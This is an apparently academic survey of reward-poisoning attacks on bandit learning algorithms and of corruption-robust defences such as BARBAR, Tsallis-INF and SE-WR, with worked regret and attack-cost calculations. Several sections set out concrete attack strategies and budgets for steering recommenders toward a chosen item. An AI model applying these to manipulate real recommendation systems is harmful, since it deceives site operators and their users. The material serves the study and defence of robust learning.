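An attacker can't steer a learner that ignores its rewards, but such a learner, like the site that rotates its articles, never learns which arm is best. A learner that always pulls arm 1 has no regret in World A but a regret of 125,000 in World B. A learner that picks an arm by coin flip every round has an expected regret of 62,500 in both worlds. Both fail premise 2, because the first has low regret only if arm 1 is the best and the second never has low regret.

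Explore-then-commit is a more useful test because the learner uses its rewards only at the start. It alternates between the arms for m rounds, picks the one with the higher average reward, and pulls it for the rest of the horizon.

Suppose again that rewards are clicks. Exploration adds m/16 to the regret, because half of the m rounds go to the worse arm. By Hoeffding's inequality, the learner then commits to the wrong arm with probability at most e^(−m/128), so its clean regret is at most

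m/16 + (T/8) · e^(−m/128).

The first term grows with m and the second shrinks. For a million rounds, the best balance is at about m = 1,250.

In World B, the attacker erases two thirds of the clicks on arm 2 during exploration. The learner shows arm 2 in m/2 rounds, so the attacker erases m/8 clicks on average. It doesn't need to erase any after round m, because the learner no longer uses its rewards. For the same reason, an attacker who arrives after round m can't influence the learner. The table gives approximate averages for a million rounds.

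| Exploration rounds m | Clean regret | Attack cost | Regret under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | at most 85 | 156 | 124,900 |
| 16,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 124,000 |
| 160,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 115,000 |
| 800,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 75,000 |

No choice of m gives explore-then-commit both low clean regret and immunity, because exploring for longer raises the clean regret in the same proportion as the budget the attacker needs. To be a no-regret learner, explore-then-commit must have an m that grows more slowly than T, so the required budget of m/8 also grows more slowly than T. If m is a fixed share of T, say a tenth, both the required budget and the clean regret are proportional to T.

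A learner can also have high clean regret and still be easy to attack. With m = 100, it commits to the wrong arm in about 9% of clean runs in World B, so its average clean regret is about 11,000. An attacker who erases about a dozen clicks raises that 9% to about 95%. High clean regret helps only if the learner incurs it by collecting data on arms that look bad, and keeps doing so regardless of the rewards it observes.

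### One attack for each learner, or one for all

"Every learner can be attacked" can mean at least three things, depending on what the attacker has to know in advance.

- **For every environment and every learner, there is an attack that works.** The attack may depend on the algorithm and on the arms' mean rewards.
- **For every environment, there is an attack that works on every learner in the class.** The attack may depend on the mean rewards but not on the algorithm.
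- **There is an attack that works in every environment on every learner in the class.** The attacker needs to know neither the mean rewards nor the algorithm.

Each statement is stronger than the one before it. That every lock has a key doesn't mean that one key opens every lock.

Only the weakest of these is needed to decide whether an immune learner exists. An immune learner has to survive every attack in every environment, so one attack designed for it that succeeds in one environment shows that it isn't immune. World B is such an environment.

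A site owner cannot stop these attacks by keeping the algorithm secret, because the attacker does not need to know which algorithm it faces. In World B, the attacker lowers arm 2's reward by 1/4 against every learner, and the algorithm affects only how often the attacker has to do this. The oracle attack works the same way.

Hiding the mean rewards from the attacker doesn't stop every attack either. Liu and Shroff claim that the strongest of the three statements holds for their ACE attack, but ACE fails against some learners. Overwriting the other arms' rewards with zeros does achieve it when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the target arm's mean is above 0.

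In linear bandits, Wang, Xu and Wang show that an attacker who knows the weights that determine the mean rewards can use one attack against every no-regret learner, in every environment where low-cost attacks are possible. With independent arms, that means every environment. Without the weights, their attacker must first spend some rounds estimating the target's reward, and the best number of rounds depends on the learner. That number is about T^(1/2) against LinUCB, the linear version of UCB, and about T^(2/5) against the more robust algorithm by Bogunovic and colleagues. They left open whether a single attack could work against every no-regret learner without knowing the weights.

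*Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* proves that if an attack succeeds against every learner with regret of order T^α, then in some problem it must change the feedback to one of them by a total of at least order T^α. The proof uses a version of Exp3 whose very small step size makes it adapt slowly. An attacker who knows that the site runs a faster-adapting learner can succeed with a much smaller total change.

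### Is "any algorithm" an overstatement?

Strictly speaking, a bandit algorithm can be immune to online data poisoning, since Liu and Shroff's attack has no effect on one that chooses arms by flipping a coin. Liu and Shroff write in their introduction that no "robust and good" algorithm can survive online poisoning, but they omit "good" after their main theorem. Zuo also omits it, summarizing their result as an attack that works "against any algorithm".

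Liu and Shroff's problem setup considers only learners with o(T) regret, and their theorem makes the stronger assumption of log T regret. That excludes some reasonable designs, such as epsilon-greedy with the slower schedule that has regret of about T^(2/3). The two-worlds argument covers those designs too, because it works for any clean regret that is o(T).

Epsilon-greedy with a fixed exploration rate is another exception, along with the coin flipper. With two arms and a 10% exploration rate, it pulls each arm in at least 5% of rounds, whatever the rewards look like. True rewards from a good arm therefore keep arriving at a steady rate, so an attacker with an o(T) budget can't keep that arm's average down indefinitely. This means the attacker can't add linear regret to what the learner already has.

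A learner that never stops exploring loses about 6,250 per million rounds in either world, so it is not a no-regret learner and the theorem doesn't apply to it. Many sites might accept that loss, but it would give them little protection. An attacker with a budget of 12,500 for every million rounds can still make the learner pull the wrong arm 95% of the time, which raises its regret to about 118,750 per million. The total budget is no longer o(T), but it is still far smaller than the damage the attack does.

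The objection is right about the wording, which matters to anyone who takes "immune" strictly. But it is little reassurance to someone running a site with a fixed amount of traffic.

### Is the result trivial?

In the example with two worlds, the attacker changes at most 8,000 of the million rewards, or 0.8%, and the rest are true. This answers a second objection, that a program will of course learn the wrong thing from false data. That would be a sufficient explanation if the attacker could falsify every reward.

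Most statistical procedures would survive an attack with a budget of 2,000. Suppose the site had decided in advance to pull each arm 500,000 times and then compare the averages. The attacker could lower arm 2's average by only 0.004, while the gap between the arms is 0.125. To reverse the result, the attacker would need a budget of more than 62,500.

The bandit algorithm is much easier to fool because it chooses its own sample. All 992,000 true rewards come from arm 1 and contain no information about arm 2, while every reward from arm 2 is false. After the first few bad results, the learner stops collecting the data that could correct them, as it should in World A. The fixed sample avoids this problem by pulling the worse arm 500,000 times, but its regret is 62,500, the same as choosing arms by coin flip.

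## Learners built for arbitrary reward sequences

Exp3 looks like a natural candidate for an immune learner because its regret bound does not assume fixed mean rewards. It solves the adversarial bandit problem, in which an adversary may choose the rewards to hurt the learner.

However, the adversary in that problem sets each arm's true reward in every round, and regret is calculated from those rewards. If it makes a good arm bad, the learner is right to leave that arm. An attacker changes only the reward the learner observes, so Exp3's bound then applies to regret calculated from the false rewards.

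Exp3's wider guarantee makes attacks easier to analyse. Garcelon and colleagues objected to ACE because its false rewards keep changing. That objection doesn't apply to an attacker who prepares a changing sequence for Exp3 in advance, because Exp3's guarantee covers such sequences.

### False losses from a preset rule

Ma and Zhou study attacks on these learners in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*. They measure feedback as a loss between 0 and 1, so a click is a loss of 0. The environment fixes the losses for every arm and round before play starts. The attacker then falsifies them by a preset rule that uses only the round number, the arm and the arm's true loss.

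Such a rule fixes each arm's apparent loss in every round in advance, so the attacked learner is equivalent to an unattacked one facing those losses. If the rule also depended on the learner's earlier choices, the false losses would no longer form a fixed sequence, and the basic guarantee for Exp3 wouldn't cover them.

The simple attack reports a loss of 1, the worst possible, whenever the learner pulls an arm other than the target, and leaves the target's losses alone. It needs one condition, that the target's true loss never rises above 1 − ρ for some fixed ρ > 0. The poisoned gap is then at least ρ, so a learner with regret of at most M·T^α, where M is a constant, makes at most

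M·T^α / ρ

non-target pulls. Each costs the attacker at most 1, so the same expression bounds the attack cost.

This is the attack that overwrites rewards with zeros, but it no longer assumes fixed means. Clicks don't quite meet the condition, because every display without a click has a loss of 1. But if visitors behave alike on average, the target's click rate can replace ρ.

### When the target already looks as bad as possible

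If the target's loss is 1 round after round, the attacker can't make the other arms look worse than the target. The attacker has to make the target look better, which means altering its loss in nearly every round of a successful attack.

Ma and Zhou keep this affordable with a margin that shrinks over time. In round t, the attacker lowers the target's loss to

1 − t^(α+ε−1)

if it is higher than that, and still reports a loss of 1 for every other arm. The attacker chooses ε between 0 and 1 − α.

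*Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* (Ma, Wu and Zhu, 2021) had already used this margin in a setting where an outsider alters the payoffs of a repeated game so that the players settle on an outcome the outsider chose. The paper explains that the margin can shrink over time as long as its sum over all rounds outgrows the learner's regret bound. Otherwise, the learner could avoid the target in every round and still keep its guarantee. The sum is about T^(α+ε)/(α+ε), which outgrows the regret bound of order T^α for any positive ε.

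The attacker lowers the target arm's losses by a total of at most order T^(α+ε) and changes the other arms' losses by a total of at most M·T^(1−ε). The second bound holds because each non-target pull adds at least the final margin, T^(α+ε−1), to a regret that cannot exceed M·T^α. A larger ε raises the first bound and lowers the second. They are of the same order at ε = (1−α)/2, where the total change is of order T^((1+α)/2).

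For a learner with α = 1/2, such as Exp3, the margin is t^(−1/4), which is 0.1 in round 10,000 and about 0.03 in round 1,000,000. Over a million rounds, the attacker changes the target's rewards by a total of up to about 42,000 and the other arms' rewards by up to about 32,000·M. The combined change is o(T), but the average per round falls slowly, since the horizon has to grow 10,000-fold for it to fall to a tenth of its value.

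An attacker cannot enter a loss of 0.97 on a site that records only whether users clicked. Instead, when the target gets no click, the attacker could record one with probability equal to the margin, which gives the same average loss. Ma and colleagues also have a version of their method for games with discrete payoffs. In the setting of Zeng and colleagues, an attacker plants false records before UCB starts. If the target's mean is near the bottom of the scale, every attack that uses close to the minimum effort must devote a fixed share of that effort to the target.

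The same steering has benign uses. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) studies a mediator who watches low-regret players repeat a game and pays them small sums to move to a better equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone). In games where all players move once, simultaneously, the average payment can fall as T^(−1/4), for a total of order T^(3/4), the same exponent as the general attack at α = 1/2. Zhang and colleagues also prove that no fixed total budget is enough once T is large.

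### The price of not knowing the learner

Neither attack requires access to the learner's code or knowledge of future losses. The general attack uses the regret rate α to set its margin, and a moderate overestimate of α only increases the total change the attack makes to the losses. The simple attack doesn't use α, although its analysis does.

This ignorance leads to the lower bound of order T^α described earlier. The slow-adapting Exp3 in Ma and Zhou's proof has a step size η of order T^(−α), which is smaller than the best choice whenever α is above 1/2. Its regret is still within order T^α, so an attacker who claims to defeat the whole class must defeat this learner too.

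A rough calculation with two arms shows why a smaller step size makes Exp3 harder to attack. The ratio of the arms' probabilities is exp(η × the difference in their estimated losses). With a million rounds and α = 2/3, the step size η is 0.0001. To move the target from a 50% chance to 90%, the attacker must shift the difference by ln 9 / η, or about 22,000. While both arms keep at least a 10% chance, falsifying a loss by 1 shifts an estimate by at most 10. The attacker therefore needs at least 2,200 in total falsification, and more if the true losses push the other way. At the usual step size of about 0.0008, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 260.

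The simple attack's total corruption is also of order T^α, so no attacker with equally little knowledge can achieve a smaller exponent across the whole class. For the general attack, there is a gap between the upper and lower bounds. At α = 1/2, the lower bound is of order T^(1/2), but the attack may need corruption of order T^(3/4).

### Exp3 and a hardened version under attack

Ma and Zhou tested the simple attack on Exp3 with two arms and 1,000,000 rounds. The target had a loss of 0.5 in every round and the other arm a loss of 0. Exp3 pulled the target in 1.5% of rounds without the attack and in 98.5% with it, at a total attack cost of 14,500. The percentages are symmetric because the attack makes the other arm worse than the target by 0.5 instead of better by 0.5, and Exp3 solves this reversed problem as well as the original.

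They also attacked ExpRb, a variant of Exp3 that Yang, Hajiesmaili and colleagues designed in *Adversarial Bandits with Corruptions* for an attacker who sees which arm the learner chose. ExpRb addresses a weakness in how Exp3 estimates rewards. Exp3 divides the reward it observes by the probability of the arm it pulled, so if that arm had a 1% chance of being pulled, changing the reward by 1 shifts the arm's running total by 100. An attacker can wait for such rounds and use its budget on them.

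ExpRb protects an arm by adding a bonus to its reward when the learner pulls it at a lower probability than ever before. If p is the current probability and q is the record low so far, the bonus is

δ = min( γ(1 − p/q), 1 ),

where γ is the attack budget the designer wants to withstand. Suppose γ = 100, the record low is 0.1 and the learner now pulls the arm at 0.0995. The bonus is 0.5, so the learner treats an observed reward of 0 as 0.5. The record then moves down, though never by more than a share 1/γ at a time, so a sudden drop in probability earns several bonuses instead of one.

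The bonuses raise the arm's running total by roughly γ(1/q − 1). An attacker who used a budget of γ entirely when the arm's probability was lowest could have removed about γ/q, so the bonuses restore nearly all of the loss. The drawback is that bad arms get bonuses too. Yang and colleagues prove that when γ equals the attacker's true budget Φ, the regret is at most of order √(TK log K) + KΦ log T.

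In Ma and Zhou's experiment, ExpRb pulled the target in 98.3%, 89.7% and 63.2% of rounds as its protection was increased. The attack changes the loss by 1 on every non-target pull, so the total change was roughly 17,000, 103,000 and 368,000. At the strongest setting, the total is about 25 times what it was against plain Exp3, but the learner still pulls the target in most rounds. This doesn't contradict the regret bound, which covers only attackers who stay within an assumed limit on total change, whereas Ma and Zhou's attacker keeps changing losses for as long as the learner returns to the other arm.

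Yang and colleagues had also proved a negative result, using the argument with two indistinguishable environments. If a learner has regret of order √T on every two-armed problem, an attacker with a budget of order T^(1/2+2ε) can raise its regret to order T^(1−ε), for any ε between 0 and 1/8. They conclude that a robust learner has to know about the attacker. The theorem supports a slightly different conclusion, that the √T guarantee makes a learner vulnerable whether or not it knows about attackers. The theorem does not apply to ExpRb with a large γ, because ExpRb then no longer has that guarantee.

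The same theorem undercuts their expectation that Tsallis-INF would do better than ExpRb, without knowing the budget, when the gaps between arms stay constant. Tsallis-INF has √T regret in every environment, and the proof uses arms with constant gaps, so the theorem applies to this case. Wang and colleagues likewise say that algorithms of this type, which aim to do well both with fixed means and with arbitrary rewards, do not work against an attacker who sees the learner's choice.

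### Low regret and resistance to promotion

A learner can keep its regret low under attack even as the attacker fully achieves its goal. Ma and Zhou describe the attacker as a seller who wants a shopping site to recommend a particular product. They use a two-armed example to distinguish the seller's goal from the site's regret.

Suppose two products have click rates of 5% and 4.9%, and the seller owns the second. If the site recommends the second product to all of its million visitors, it gets 1,000 fewer clicks than if it had always recommended the first. A learner that guarantees regret of at most 1,000 can therefore give the seller every recommendation without violating that guarantee. If the click rates are equal, the regret is zero however the site divides its visitors between them.

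With fixed click rates, a regret bound does limit how often a clearly worse target is shown. If the regret under attack is at most R and the target's gap is Δ, the learner shows the target at most R/Δ times. For R = 5,000 and a million visitors, a gap of 0.02 limits the target to 250,000 displays, but a gap of 0.005 allows the target to be shown to every visitor. The regret bound therefore gives the least protection to a rival whose product is only slightly better than the target.

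Later defences for arbitrary rewards have mostly improved the regret bound. The most recent is in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026). It applies when d numbers describe each arm and the reward is a weighted sum of them, with weights that may change every round. Instead of dividing by probability as Exp3 does, the algorithm uses an estimate and controls, separately for each arm, how sensitive that estimate is to false rewards. For K arms and a known budget C, its regret is of order √(dT log K) + dC, up to logarithmic factors. This bound is close to the best possible, but it still doesn't determine which of two nearly equal arms the algorithm will display more often.

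Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits*, come closer to a defence against promotion, although promotion is not their stated subject. They call a learner fair if it is more likely to choose one arm than another only when that arm has the higher expected reward for the current visitor. This must hold for every possible visitor in every round, with probability close to 1. Their learner meets this condition by choosing with equal probability among arms whose order is not yet clear from the data.

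Without further protection, this learner is also easy to attack. Zhang and Wang consider two arms that are equally good for some group of visitors. An attacker who knows the true reward functions falsifies early feedback from that group, and the total change grows only as a power of log T. The learner then unfairly favours one arm in a number of rounds proportional to T. The order of its regret bound stays the same, so a site that monitored only its regret would probably miss the attack.

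Their defence assumes a known budget C. When rewards are linear in the visitor's characteristics, it adds exploration rounds in proportion to C and, in round t, widens the margin within which it treats arms as tied by an amount proportional to C/t. The learner stays fair under attack, with regret of order log²T + C. With two arms, a target that is no better than the other for a given visitor therefore never has more than a 50% chance of being shown, except with probability at most 1/T. The regret bound alone couldn't guarantee this when the arms are nearly tied.

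Besides a known budget, both versions of the defence need the relationship between visitors and rewards to stay fixed. The linear version also needs each arm to be clearly the best for some share of visitors. In Exp3's setting, that relationship isn't fixed. The better arm may change from one round to the next, so past data can't establish which arm to display next. Ma and Zhou left defence against promotion as an open problem, and it appears to remain open for arbitrary reward sequences.

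## Whether the attacker acts before or after seeing the choice

The attacks and defenses published in 2018 and 2019 are compatible, though they seem to conflict, because they make different assumptions about when the adversary acts and which of its changes are counted. Jun and colleagues, followed by Liu and Shroff, described attacks that steer low-regret bandit algorithms with small total changes to the rewards. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris and colleagues) and *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) presented algorithms that keep regret low under tampering without knowing in advance how much there will be.

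### False rewards chosen before the draw

In the model of Lykouris and colleagues, each round runs as follows.

1. The learner sets the probability with which it will pull each arm.
2. The world draws a reward for every arm, including those the learner will not pull.
3. The adversary sees these rewards, the learner's probabilities and everything that happened in earlier rounds. It may replace any arm's reward with a false one between 0 and 1.
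4. The learner draws an arm and receives that arm's reward, true or false.

This is the corrupting adversary. It knows almost as much as the attacker of the earlier sections and lacks only the result of the current random draw. Its cost is

C = Σ_t max_a |false reward of arm a − true reward of arm a|,

the largest change to any arm in each round, summed over all rounds. The corrupting adversary therefore pays for changes to arms that the learner never pulls. The attack cost used so far counts only changes to rewards that the learner receives.

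The same distinction has several names. Di and Gu call the corrupting adversary "weak" and the attacker "strong", while Wang and colleagues call them "medium" and "strong".

### What it costs to hide a good arm

In World B, the learner pulled arm 2 at most 8,000 times in a million rounds, and the attacker lowered the reward by 1/4 each time, for a total of at most 2,000. Suppose the learner pulls arm 2 in a random 0.8% of rounds.

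The corrupting adversary acts before seeing the learner's choice, so it doesn't know in which rounds the learner will pick arm 2. To be sure that arm 2 never shows its true reward, it has to lower that reward in all one million rounds, by a total of 250,000. The learner can lose at most 125,000, so the total change to the rewards is larger than the loss it causes.

Skipping rounds doesn't help an adversary that acts before the draw. If it corrupts a tenth of the rounds, it reaches only about a tenth of the pulls of arm 2, and the learner receives the true reward from the rest. In general, if the learner pulls an arm with probability q, hiding that arm takes 1/q times as much corruption before the draw as after it, which is 125 times as much in this example.

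The attacker needs less corruption than the adversary only when the learner randomises. UCB's next choice follows from its history, so a corrupting adversary who knows the algorithm can work out which arm comes next and alter only that arm's reward. The adversary's total corruption is then 2,000, the same as the attacker's.

How the attack's cost is counted matters as much as the order of moves. The attack in World B always lowers arm 2's reward by 1/4, so an adversary could set it for every round before play begins. The learner would receive the same rewards and make the same mistakes. If only the changes that reached the learner counted, the cost would again be about 2,000, and no no-regret learner could be immune. Ma and Zhou's simple attack on Exp3 is also preset, and they count its cost this way. An attacker who sees the choice can avoid the cost of changes that would have no effect.

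### How random pulls dilute corruption

Lykouris and colleagues start from active arm elimination, an algorithm that pulls all remaining arms in turn and drops an arm for good once its observed rewards are clearly worse than another's. A few false rewards at the start can make it drop the best arm, and it can't correct the mistake because it never pulls that arm again.

The remedy is to run two copies of this algorithm. If C is 1,000, a slow copy chooses the arm in about one round in 1,000, picked at random, and a fast copy chooses in the rest. Each copy learns only from its own rounds. The adversary can't tell in advance which copy will choose, so the slow copy receives on average at most 1 of the 1,000 units of corruption, which is too little to mislead it for long. When the slow copy drops an arm, the fast copy must drop it too.

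When the total corruption C is unknown, the algorithm runs about log₂ T copies, or 20 for a million rounds, each half as active as the one before. However large C is, some copy is slow enough to be nearly free of corruption, and its decisions overrule those of the faster copies. A copy needs on the order of 1/Δ² pulls to detect a gap of Δ, and one that runs once in C rounds needs C times as many rounds to collect them. In the meantime, the faster copies may be pulling the wrong arm.

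Gupta and colleagues reduce this penalty with an algorithm called BARBAR, which never drops an arm. It works in epochs, each roughly four times as long as the last. In each epoch, it pulls each arm a number of times roughly proportional to 1/Δ̂², where Δ̂ is the gap it estimated for that arm in the previous epoch. It spreads these pulls randomly over the epoch, and it discards each epoch's data once the next epoch ends.

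Their central lemma bounds how far corruption can shift the learner's estimates. If the adversary uses C_m of its budget in an epoch of N_m rounds, each arm's average is off by at most 2C_m/N_m, apart from ordinary noise. N_m counts every round in the epoch, not just those in which the learner pulled that arm. For example, suppose an epoch has 100,000 rounds, the learner pulls one arm about 1,000 times, and the budget is 500. An adversary that acts before seeing the learner's choices can shift that arm's average by at most 0.01, while an attacker that sees them first can use the whole budget on those 1,000 pulls and shift it by 0.5.

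BARBAR's regret is of order

KC + Σ_a (log T / Δ_a) · log((K/δ) log T)

with probability at least 1 − δ. For two articles with a gap of 0.02 and a budget of 1,000, the corruption term KC is 2,000 clicks. The corresponding term for Lykouris and colleagues' algorithm is about KC/Δ, or 100,000 clicks, which is more than the 20,000 that a site could lose in a million rounds. (Both figures leave out constants and logarithms.)

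However, BARBAR multiplies its planned pulls by a large factor, 1,024 times a logarithm. With two articles at click rates of 5% and 3%, a horizon of 100 million visitors and δ at 5%, the algorithm as published would divide its first 25 million visitors evenly between the articles before favouring the better one. Even without an attack, the site would lose about 250,000 clicks in that time. A smaller constant would probably work in practice, but the proof doesn't cover it.

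A bound of this form makes BARBAR immune to the corrupting adversary. For any fixed set of arms, if C is o(T), then so is the regret. The two-worlds argument doesn't rule this out, because the adversary now needs corruption proportional to T to imitate World A.

Gupta and colleagues show that some loss is unavoidable, using two arms whose true rewards are always 0 and 1. In each of the first 2C rounds, an adversary swaps the rewards with probability 1/2, so its changes total C on average. The arms look identical to the learner during these rounds, so it picks the wrong one half of the time and loses C. No algorithm can do better, even if it knows C.

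### Tsallis-INF and the current bounds

Zimmert and Seldin reached a corruption term of order C, without the factor K, by starting from an algorithm in the family of Exp3. Like Exp3, Tsallis-INF keeps a running total L_a of estimated losses and always randomises. The difference is in how quickly it gives up on an arm. Exp3's probabilities shrink exponentially as the losses grow, while Tsallis-INF pulls arm a with probability

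4 / (η_t(L_a − x))²,

where η_t is a step size of order 1/√t and x is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. When an arm is worse by a steady Δ, its probability in round t falls to about 1/(Δ²t). Over T rounds this gives about (log T)/Δ² pulls, the least a learner needs in order to be sure about the arm. The algorithm doesn't need to know C, T or the gaps.

Zimmert and Seldin also have a bound in which the corruption appears only as √C, but it measures regret in the rewards the learner receives. With two arms, a gap of 0.1, a million rounds and C = 10,000, this bound is about 4,600. Converting to true rewards can add up to 2C, raising the bound to about 24,600. Masoudian and Seldin (2021), in *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits*, tightened the logarithm in the √C bound, which helps most when C is nearly proportional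 to T.

Most of the progress since then has extended these guarantees. BARBAR's factor of K arises because an adversary can spend its budget in one epoch making all the arms look equal, so the next epoch gives every arm a full set of pulls and becomes up to K times as long. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025) removes this factor by fixing the length of each epoch in advance and giving all leftover pulls to the arm that did best in the previous one.

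The table compares the bounds in true rewards, without constants or the logarithms in the corruption term.

| Algorithm | Regret due to corruption | Regret on clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | KC · Σ 1/Δ_a | Σ log²T / Δ_a |
| Gupta and colleagues (BARBAR) | KC | Σ log²T / Δ_a |
| Zimmert and Seldin (Tsallis-INF) | C | Σ log T / Δ_a |
| Hu and Chen (BARBAT) | C | Σ log²T / Δ_a |

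Tsallis-INF still has the best rates in this table, although its proof assumes a single best arm. Hu and Chen report that a 2024 algorithm by Jin and colleagues achieves the same rates without that assumption. Because no learner can avoid a loss of order C, this part of the problem is essentially solved.

Hu and Chen's method also works when the learner can update only a few times. With M batches, the corruption term grows by a factor of T^(1/(M+3)), which is about 1.8 for a site that serves a million visitors and updates nightly for three weeks. The term for clean data grows at least tenfold.

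For linear bandits with d numbers per arm, Di and Gu list matching upper and lower bounds on the regret that corruption adds. Up to logarithms, it is of order √d·C if the attacker acts before the learner draws an arm and d·C if it acts afterward, though the two models measure C differently. With 100 numbers per arm, seeing the choice makes each unit of budget ten times as harmful. These bounds allow clean regret of order d√T. A learner with logarithmic clean regret can lose much more to corruption, as shown by the two-worlds argument.

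### An attack that never looks at the choice

Randomising does not make an algorithm safe, even against the corrupting adversary. *Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Xu, Kumar and Abernethy, 2021) describes a three-phase attack that defeats UCB, epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling without seeing what they choose.

1. For C₁ rounds, every arm pays 0.
2. For C₂ rounds, the target pays 1 and every other arm pays 0.
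3. The adversary stops.

In the first phase, the adversary exploits the fact that hiding an arm takes a lot of corruption only when the learner rarely pulls it. At the start, all the arms look alike, so the learner pulls each one often. The adversary lowers the good arm's average during this period. Afterwards the learner rarely pulls that arm, so it receives too few true rewards to correct the average.

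In one experiment, UCB faces two arms with means of 0.9 and 0.8 for 50,000 rounds, and the attacker's target is the second arm. The attack has two phases, of C₁ = 34 and C₂ = 66 rounds. After the first phase, each arm has 17 pulls and an average of 0. This version of UCB adds a bonus of √(ln T / N_a), so the better arm's index is √(10.8/17), or just under 0.80. The second phase raises the target's average to about 0.80, and its bonus keeps its index above the other arm's. From then on, UCB almost never pulls the better arm. The attacker alters only the first 100 rounds, 0.2% of the total, and the learner loses nearly 5,000 in reward. Altering 100 rounds is also enough against Thompson sampling, and altering 300 is enough against epsilon-greedy.

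Xu and colleagues prove a general result for what they call mean-based learners, which meet three conditions.

- The probability of pulling each arm depends only on the arms' average rewards and on how many times the learner has pulled each one.
- Raising an arm's average never makes the learner less likely to pull it.
- If an arm doesn't have the highest average, further pulls with the same average never make the learner more likely to choose it.

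For every mean-based learner with sublinear clean regret, there is an environment in which an adversary can cause linear regret by corrupting o(T) rounds. A round counts as corrupted if the adversary changes any arm's reward in it. Since no reward can change by more than 1, C is also o(T). The theorem does not show that such an attack works in every environment.

The results for the standard algorithms are stronger, because the adversary also chooses the target. If the target's mean is μ, corrupting on the order of K log T/μ² rounds makes UCB and Thompson sampling pull it in all but about that many rounds, with high probability. Epsilon-greedy with a fixed exploration rate ε requires corrupting Tε/μ + K rounds, up to logarithmic factors. The target's mean can't be too small, because the target has to keep its lead on true rewards after the adversary stops. With a click rate of 3%, for example,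 1/μ² is about 1,100. The adversary also needs to know the algorithm to set C₁ and C₂, but it can estimate μ from the rewards it sees during the first phase.

The theorem doesn't apply to the robust algorithms because they don't rely on a single average over all past rewards. BARBAR bases each epoch on data from the previous one, so early false rewards soon lose their influence. Lykouris and colleagues' algorithm runs several copies of a bandit algorithm and keeps separate averages for each. Exp3 and Tsallis-INF divide each observed loss by the probability of pulling that arm, so one true reward from a rarely pulled arm has a large effect on that arm's estimate.

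### Which order fits a real feedback channel

An intruder who edits click records sees the choice first, so the guarantees against the corrupting adversary don't apply.

Click fraud is harder to classify, but the corrupting adversary is a better model of it, as long as the cost counts visits. Lykouris and colleagues give the example of a bot that keeps searching for terms that trigger a rival's advertisement and then doesn't click on it. The bot sees the advertisement before it responds, but it has to start the search before the site chooses which advertisement to show. Each fake visit is therefore a round that the bot commits to in advance, with a response ready for every advertisement that might appear. The bot can't change what real visitors do, so it can't wait for the site to show the rival's advertisement to a real person and then erase that person's click.

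The difference shows up in the numbers. Suppose two advertisements have click rates of 5% and 3%, and bots always click on the second and never on the first. If bots make up a share f of the visits, the second looks better once

0.03(1 − f) + f > 0.05(1 − f),

which means that f must exceed about 2%. Over a million visits, the bots need about 20,000 fake ones, and the site loses about 20,000 real clicks. In the earlier example with the same click rates, an intruder who edited the records caused a similar loss by erasing about 2,000 clicks. The bots need ten times as much tampering, and their cost grows in proportion to traffic. Still, 2% of traffic is not much. A guarantee that regret stays within order C gives little protection here, because the budget is already as large as the most the site could lose.

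A site can't hide its choice of article from the visitor who sees it, but it could hide the choice from whoever handles the clicks afterwards, for example by encrypting the article's identity until the click record is final. An intruder who altered clicks without knowing which article was shown would be weaker than the corrupting adversary, who can at least prepare a different false reward for each arm. Most of the altered clicks would come from whichever article the site was already showing most.

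The learner's choice needs to stay secret only until the reward is final. The bounds hold even though the corrupting adversary knows the learner's probabilities and all its past choices. Only the current random draw is secret, so the site has to use random numbers that an intruder can't predict. UCB has no random draw to hide. Secrecy also gives little protection in the first rounds, when a learner with K arms pulls each about equally often. An attacker who can't see the choice then needs at most about K times as much corruption to hide an arm's true rewards, so a site benefits from secrecy only if its learner can recover from a bad start.

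## What a learner can guarantee against a limited budget

Every no-regret learner is vulnerable, but a designer can choose a budget C and build a learner that keeps its regret low against any attacker who stays within it, even one who sees each choice before altering the reward. Wang and colleagues work out how much regret this protection adds, both when the learner knows C and when it doesn't.

### Wider intervals for a known budget

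Their basic algorithm is SE-WR, short for successive elimination with wide confidence radius. Like active arm elimination, it pulls the remaining arms in turn. After N pulls of each, it drops every arm whose average is below the highest average by more than

2 · ( √( ln(2KT/δ) / N ) + C/N ),

where δ is the error probability that the designer accepts. The square root allows for noise, as in ordinary successive elimination. The C/N term allows for the attacker, who cannot shift an average of N rewards by more than C/N with a total budget of C. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner therefore never drops the best arm. Lykouris and colleagues had proposed the same rule against the corrupting adversary, but it makes no use of secrecy, so it also works when the attacker moves last.

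With two arms whose click rates are 75% and 25%, a million rounds, δ = 0.05 and C = 1,000, the logarithm is 18.2. For simplicity, this example assumes that the averages of the true rewards equal the click rates exactly. Without the C/N term, the learner drops the bad arm once 2√(18.2/N) falls below the gap of 0.5, which takes 292 pulls of each arm. With the term, it takes 5,235. The learner keeps pulling an arm that already looks clearly worse in case the attacker caused the difference, and these extra pulls raise its clean regret from 146 to about 2,620.

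An attacker can use the budget to delay the learner's decision. Lowering the good arm's rewards by a total of 1,000 narrows the observed gap by 1,000/N after N pulls of each arm. The learner then needs 7,475 pulls of each arm, and its regret is about 3,740.

The learner with ordinary intervals does far worse. An attacker can erase every click on the good arm and add one to every display of the bad arm that got none. After 73 pulls of each arm, the learner drops the good arm and never tries it again. The attacker has altered about 110 rewards, and the learner loses nearly 500,000 clicks.

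Wang and colleagues prove that SE-WR drops an arm with gap Δ after at most

64 ln(2KT/δ) / Δ² + 8C/Δ

pulls, again with probability at least 1 − δ. Each of those pulls adds Δ to the regret, so the attacker's contribution is at most 8C per arm, whatever the gap. A smaller gap takes more pulls to detect, but each pull costs less. Summed over the arms, the regret is of order

Σ_a (log T)/Δ_a + KC.

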